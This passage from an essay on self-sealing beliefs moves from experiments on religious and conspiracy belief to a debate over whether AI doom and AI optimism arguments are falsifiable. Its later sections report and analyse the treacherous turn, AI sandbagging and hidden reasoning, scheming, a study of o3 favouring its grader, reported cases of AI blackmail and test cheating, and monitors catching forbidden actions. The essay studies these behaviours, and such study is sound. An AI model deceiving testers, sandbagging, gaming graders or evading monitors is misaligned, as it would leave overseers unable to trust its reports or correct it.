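- Religious participants reported stronger beliefs after reading that God's existence will always be untestable than after reading that science might one day investigate it.
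- American adults gave less extreme opinions of President Obama's performance when the researchers told them that they could look up his record on matters such as job creation at any moment.

The other two looked at what people do under threat:

- Religious participants read either a neutral passage or one claiming that the discovery of the Higgs boson removed society's need for God. Those who read the critical passage put more weight on untestable reasons for belief, such as the need for God in order to live a moral life, relative to testable ones such as archaeological evidence.
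- Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage were more inclined to call it a matter of moral opinion, rather than of fact, after reading a passage that went against their side.

These results fit the idea that people shield their beliefs from refutation when they need to. But the samples were fairly small, averaging about 144 people per experiment, and each experiment measured a shift in emphasis over a few minutes. None tested whether doctrines with untestable parts last longer. There is nothing wrong with calling same-sex marriage a moral question, but it looks bad that people do so more readily when the facts are against them. The Obama result suggests a remedy, since people became more moderate once they knew that anyone could check.

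Two older findings made believers seem far more stubborn than this, but neither has held up well. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages, predicted a great flood for 21 December and promised that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under false pretences. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) they reported that when the flood did not come, the members kept their beliefs and started looking for converts. The case helped to launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel tension when evidence conflicts with a belief they have invested in, and try to explain the evidence away. Boudry and Braeckman call the case a "classic illustration".

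Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly unsealed archives to show that nearly the reverse happened. The group had been seeking converts well before the date, and afterwards Martin recanted and the group dissolved. The researchers had also interfered, including by fabricating psychic messages, and Riecken later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climactic events.

Boudry and Braeckman also relied on reviews by J. Gordon Melton and Lorne Dawson, who concluded that groups often survive a failed prophecy. Kelly objects that surviving groups are much easier to find and study than defunct ones. Of Melton's five examples of survival, two fell apart immediately, one lost many of its members, and the fate of another can't be verified. Kelly cites a 1970 study of the Jehovah's Witnesses as evidence that failed predictions reduced their preaching. Boudry and Braeckman's 2012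 paper cites the same study as evidence that reinterpreting the failures renewed their preaching, and both could be true at different times.

Kelly's findings count more against the psychology in *How Convenient!* than against the idea of selection, which implies that we should expect many groups to collapse. But Martin's group collapsed even though she had an excuse that no evidence could have refuted. On the morning of the 21st, she announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. To find out how much a good excuse helps, researchers would have to compare groups that had one with groups that didn't, including groups that disappeared.

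The other finding is the "backfire effect". In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some conservatives believed more strongly that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 participants, and reported in 2019 that none reliably produced the effect. People generally moved towards the facts, though not always far. Nyhan has since agreed that backfire effects are rare and cannot explain why political misperceptions last.

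A 2024 study in *Science* by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand is perhaps the most direct test of whether conspiracy believers can be persuaded. They asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and the evidence for it in their own words. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI model GPT-4 Turbo. The model argued against the theory with some participants and discussed an unrelated subject with a control group. In the first group, belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, which would take someone from 80 to about 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect had not faded two months later, and it appeared even among people who said the theory was important to them.

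A 20% drop still leaves many people believing, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that believers are closed to evidence. Evidence also seems to have caused the drop. In a 2025 follow-up, the same researchers varied the model's instructions and found that the effect disappeared when the model had to persuade people without facts.

*Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* complicates this a little. The chatbot offered no facts and only asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and what reservations they had. Belief still fell on average, and by about as much when people reflected without the chatbot. But the researchers chose people who rated their belief between 6 and 9 out of 10, so all of them presumably had some doubts. People chosen for high ratings also tend to give slightly lower ones the next time, which may account for part of the drop.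 Belief in ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, fell by a similar amount.

The people most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere did not change their ratings significantly. They may be closer to conspiracy theorists in Napolitano's strict sense. If so, there are probably fewer such theorists than surveys of conspiracy belief suggest.

### Reasoning normally from unusual assumptions

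Even a believer who hardly moves may be reasoning properly. Poth and Dolega, in *Believing Conspiracy Theories*, apply a Bayesian model by the philosopher Michael Strevens to the problem of which assumption to blame when a prediction fails. Let *h* be the central belief and *a* an auxiliary hypothesis, and suppose that together they predict something that doesn't happen. In Strevens's simplified case, the new probability of *h* is:

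P(*h*) × [1 − P(*a* | *h*)] / [1 − P(*a* | *h*) × P(*h*)]

Here P(*a* | *h*) is the probability of the auxiliary if the central belief is true. The formula is easier to use in odds form, because the failed prediction multiplies the odds of *h* by 1 − P(*a* | *h*).

For example, suppose a woman is 90% sure that plotters demolished a building with explosives. She expects an honest laboratory to find residue in the dust, but the laboratory finds none. If she was 90% sure that the laboratory was honest, her odds on the plot fall from 9:1 to 0.9:1, which leaves her 47% sure of it. If she was only 50% sure that the laboratory was honest, she remains 82% sure of the plot, and her confidence in the laboratory falls to 9%. To others she seems to be making excuses, but she has followed the rules of probability exactly.

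The effect of further negative results depends on how she thinks the laboratories are connected. If she judges each one separately and gives each a 50% chance of being honest, every further negative result halves her odds that there was a plot, and after four laboratories her confidence is down to 36%. If she thinks the same plotters control all of them, only the first result lowers her confidence, because she has already concluded that if there was a plot, the laboratories are all lying. A doctrine that says a single group controls every source of evidence can therefore make a normal reasoner almost impossible to persuade.

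Poth and Dolega conclude that if conspiracy believers are irrational, it is because of their initial biases and their failure to settle, over time, on beliefs that the evidence supports well. This seems right for some believers, and it helps explain the chatbot results, since people who update normally should respond to good evidence that is new to them. The participants in the death penalty experiment may also have been less irrational than they appear, since it can be reasonable to look harder for mistakes in a study that contradicts what you already have good grounds to believe.

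Bayesian explanations can make almost any amount of stubbornness look rational if researchers choose the believer's starting assumptions after seeing how the believer responds to evidence. The explanation can then fit any response, much as a self-sealing belief can fit any evidence. Researchers can avoid this by asking people how much they trust a laboratory before showing them its results, then checking whether their beliefs change as much as Bayes' rule predicts.

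## Are the arguments for AI doom or AI optimism self-sealing?

AI doom is the claim that building superhuman AI would probably end in human extinction or permanent loss of control. AI optimism is the claim that advanced AI will probably be safe, or be made safe by ordinary means. Each side accuses the other of explaining away unwelcome evidence. Some arguments on both sides do this, but people can defend either claim without it. Researchers have also begun to run experiments whose results could count against one side or the other.

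### If an AI could be pretending

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a detailed case for AI doom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that the first superintelligent AI could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that great intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and that most goals would give an AI reason to take resources that people need to live. An obvious reply is that people could keep each new AI in a closed environment and release it only after it has behaved well in many tests. Bostrom's answer was the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once they cannot stop it.

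Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compared this answer to sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue that a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering. Much suffering seems pointless, they say, so some of it probably is. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons we can't understand, so suffering that seems pointless to us doesn't show that any of it is. Bostrom similarly argues that an AI seeming safe doesn't show that it is safe. Both he and the sceptical theists appeal to a mind far more capable than ours.

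Danaher worries about where the suspicion would stop. Bostrom also thinks an AI might fail tests on purpose to hide its abilities, and might disguise its thoughts if it suspected that programmers were reading them. How, then, do we know that IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson isn't already biding its time? Danaher draws two opposite conclusions and doesn't choose between them:

- The treacherous turn is absurd. It restates David Hume's point that past sunrises cannot prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which we rightly ignore in everyday life. We should go on trusting careful tests.
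- Bostrom is right and has not gone far enough. We should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has already made the turn.

Neither conclusion seems to follow. A friendly AI and a hostile AI that is good at pretending would both pass the test, so a pass doesn't change the odds between them, just as an empty search doesn't help us tell whether there is nothing to find or it is perfectly concealed. The treacherous turn therefore gives no reason to think that an AI is hostile, and Bostrom has to rely on his claims about goals and resources for that. But a pass does count against the AI being hostile and bad at pretending, and Watson's designers had good grounds for thinking that it could not plan a deception at all.

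Unless AIs become skilled at deception all at once, there should also be a period when they try to deceive people and do it badly. Bostrom allows for a brief period like this, just after an AI first realizes that deception would be useful. If that period lasts longer than he feared, testers should see clumsy attempts before skilled ones.

### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that because engineers train AIs rather than writing their goals line by line, a superintelligent AI would end up with strange goals nobody intended, much as evolution produced people who love ice cream. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that this theory makes no testable predictions about the AIs that come before the catastrophe.

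The three critics founded Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers and aims to automate all work. The book calls for a treaty to stop any research that could lead to superintelligence, so they have a commercial interest in the book being wrong, though their argument could still be sound.

Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day and hardly anyone catches it plotting to kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies trained chatbots to sound friendly, so friendly talk is weak evidence of their goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The comparison is a fair answer to anyone who treats a mere possibility as likely. But we know a lot about why colleagues bring cookies, and they haven't been repeatedly trained to do it, as chatbots have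 been trained to sound friendly.

The essay also calls the theory unfalsifiable, yet says that it would "most naturally predict" plots that we don't see. The absence of those plots would be evidence against the theory. S.K., who answered the essay online point by point, replies that no current AI could survive without people or take over the world, so it would gain nothing by trying. This excuse is better than most because Bostrom had already said in 2014 that a hostile AI would wait until it was strong enough.

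Yudkowsky and Soares make a weaker argument when they use bad behaviour as evidence. They list six cases, including an AI model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and they say these look just like what their theory predicts. If so, the absence of such cases would have counted against it. Suppose the chance of seeing cases like these by now was 90% if the theory is true and 50% if its rival is. Seeing them multiplies the odds on the theory by 1.8, and seeing none would have divided the odds by five. Anyone who counts bad behaviour as evidence for the theory therefore has to count good behaviour as evidence against it, even if that evidence is weaker.

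The theory offers few early tests mainly because Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp break. Before it, AIs are too weak to kill everyone, and after it, a safety method has to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect this. They think AIs will pass through a stage where, like Microsoft today, they are hard to shut down but unable to take over the world, and that people will find and fix problems along the way. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also finds the break far from certain. The two sides partly disagree about how much evidence there will be before it is too late, and we can learn something about that by watching how quickly AI abilities grow.

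### Can an untestable claim be true?

*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), by Vojta Kovařík and his co-authors, examines one argument for doom, that pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction. It lists the properties a model would need to be useful for evaluating this argument. A model simple enough to study may lack them, in which case finding no danger in it would not be reassuring.

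Kovařík compares our position to that of people who have spent their lives in a bunker. They see things fall but never see two objects attract each other, so Newton's law of gravity would seem strange and untestable to them, even though it is true. The comparison also offers some hope, because with enough ingenuity they could have detected the slight attraction between objects in the bunker. Henry Cavendish measured it indoors in 1798, using lead balls.

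If nobody can test a claim, nobody can test its denial either, so untestability is a reason to be less sure, not a reason to prefer optimism. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a journalist that their chance of being killed by AI was 99.5%, but Kovařík's argument does not support a number like that.

Other defenders say that we can sometimes predict where a process will end without predicting its course. We can't say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but we can be almost certain that it will have decayed within the hour. Most of us can't predict the moves of a strong chess program, but we know it will beat us. These examples show that such predictions are possible, but physicists have timed the decay of many atoms, and chess programs have won many games. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligent AI, so the prediction of doom has to rest on theory.

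Yudkowsky, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, explains why relying on a track record also involves theory. In his parable, a spokesman for a fraudulent investment fund boasts that past investors got back 144% of their money after two years, and dismisses doubts about the fund as speculation. But we would expect the same payments from an honest fund and from one that pays old investors with new investors' money. To predict what will happen to the next investors, we need a view about which kind of fund it is.

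Yudkowsky adds that being easy to refute doesn't make a claim more likely. A single tails would refute the claim that a coin always lands heads, while no single toss could refute the claim that it is fair. This doesn't give us a reason to believe that coins found in the street always land heads.

He is right about this, but the parable works partly because we know about real funds that collapsed in this way. With AI, the doubter has to show that a hidden change of behaviour is likely, but has no such history to draw on.

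### Saying in advance what would count

Believers in AI risk can answer the charge that their arguments are self-sealing by saying beforehand what would change their minds. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI "scheming", did this in *How will we update about scheming?* (2025). An AI schemes if it pretends to share its developers' aims in order to gain power later. Greenblatt thinks this is much more likely if AIs become good at reasoning that leaves no readable record. While AIs plan in written text, researchers can at least check that text for signs of scheming.

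He has since lowered his estimate of the chance that AIs will scheme before they can do AI research by themselves, mainly because he now thinks unreadable reasoning is less likely to arrive by then. He has also admitted he was wrong to expect companies to train away obvious cheating before releasing a model. But he had never thought scheming was likely at this stage. In a plan he drafted in October 2024, he put the chance at about 4% even for AIs well beyond Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so the absence of scheming so far should change his view only slightly. He didn't publish that plan, so his critics couldn't hold him to the number.

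Others have changed their minds too. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives reasons that earlier theorizing had often missed for why DeepSeek's model R1 does not scheme. For example, R1 learned from human writing, so it is unlikely to become a helpful agent with a secret plot. Carlsmith ends a long theoretical report with *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, which describes experiments that might help settle the question.

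In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues studied what AIs learn to pursue during reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, and whatever earns a high score from a grader is strengthened. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what they had been taught the grader rewarded.

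This was a real test, because later versions should not have moved towards the grader if the training had only made the model better at serving people. The result supports the worry that training can instil a goal nobody intended, though a goal of getting high scores is very different from a plan to kill everyone. It also can't distinguish a model that seeks high scores for their own sake from one that seeks them to protect some other goal, since both would side with the grader.

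In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misaligned goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. If they would not, a reassuring result is weak support for optimism, and believers in doom can't treat it as a sign of concealment either.

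### Measuring how well an AI can hide

Boudry's rule of thumb rejects a conspiracy theory if only superhuman plotters could have hidden the evidence. Applying this rule mechanically would rule out AI doom before anyone had looked at the arguments, because AI doom concerns an agent that is superhuman by definition. A more useful question is where the belief in the agent's cunning comes from. Conspiracy believers tend to infer the plotters' cunning from the lack of evidence, whereas researchers can measure how cunning an AI is.

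They can, for example, tell a model to do something forbidden without alerting a monitor, and count how often the monitor catches it. If it catches eight attempts in ten, a month without alarms is fairly good evidence that nothing is wrong. If it catches one in ten, a month without alarms is much weaker evidence. A believer might object that the model got caught on purpose, to seem harmless. That is worth checking too, perhaps by testing whether the model does suspiciously better on other tasks that need the same skills. But someone who responds to every such check by claiming that the model is even more cunning is doing what Boudry warned about.

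The claim that today's models are already plotting and have fooled every test comes close to being an epistemic black hole, because it treats the lack of evidence for plotting as a sign of deception. The claim that a future AI far more capable than people could fool our tests doesn't have this problem, since it doesn't rely on that inference.

Boudry's own objection to AI doom is about AIs' motives. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks had argued that natural selection would give AIs drives for self-preservation and dominance. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich replied that AI development is more like the domestication of animals, since people decide which systems to keep and can select for obedience. They agreed that AIs could become very dangerous if they "went feral" and began to reproduce and compete without human supervision. This is an ordinary disagreement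 that evidence can bear on. The o3 experiment suggests one difficulty for the comparison with domestication, because a developer can select only for behaviour that the grader rewards, and a model that has learned to get high scores from its grader may look obedient without being so.

### Does AI optimism explain away its failures?

The Mechanize essay can itself be read as a set of defenses against refutation. Barnett and colleagues count AIs' good behaviour in daily use as evidence of safety, along with the way OpenAI's models became more controllable as the company found and patched problems. They describe bad behaviour as human rather than alien, as rare, or as the result of someone giving the AI strange inputs that future AIs are unlikely to face. Each of these points may be correct, but together they leave little that a current AI could do that would count as evidence against the optimists'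 view.

"Human" covers more behaviour than any of the other descriptions, including both blackmail and seizing power. S.K. replies that if AIs have human drives, making them safe could be no easier than keeping Germans from endorsing Nazism. S.K. also mentions behaviour that is harder to call human, such as the obsession with spirals that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed. Unless optimists say beforehand what would count as alien, they can call any behaviour human by finding a person who once did something similar.

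A reader who replied to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that when researchers demonstrate dangerous behaviour, people dismiss the experiment as a toy. That dismissal is sometimes justified. A scenario built to tempt a model into blackmail shows that the model is capable of blackmail, but provides little evidence of how often it would happen in an office. Good behaviour in an artificial test then deserves the same doubt, and critics who reject one demonstration should be able to describe another that would convince them.

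Barnett and colleagues partly meet this demand. They ask only for a theory that makes successful predictions about earlier systems, not for an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They also treat the rarity of AI plots as evidence for their side, so they must count the discovery of such plots as evidence against it. It would help if they said how many plots, and of what kind, would be enough.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has a different complaint, that critics keep shifting their standards. He says people first denied that human-level AI was coming, then accepted that it was but denied that it would kill everyone, and now object that the prediction of doom is unfalsifiable. This is a fair criticism of anyone who has held all three positions. But often different people held them, and a critic who expected rapid progress all along hasn't shifted their standards.

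The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have gone further than most sceptics of AI doom in naming a condition that would prove them wrong. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will spread gradually through society, as electricity did, and that familiar kinds of regulation and engineering can manage its risks. Later that year, in a joint article with Kokotajlo and others who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, they agreed that if strong artificial general intelligence were developed and deployed in the near future, it would not be a normal technology. Events could therefore refute their view well before any catastrophe. But this condition mostly tests how fast AI advances and spreads. If such an AI arrived soon and proved harmless, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong that AI is a normal technology, even though the optimists would still be right about its safety.
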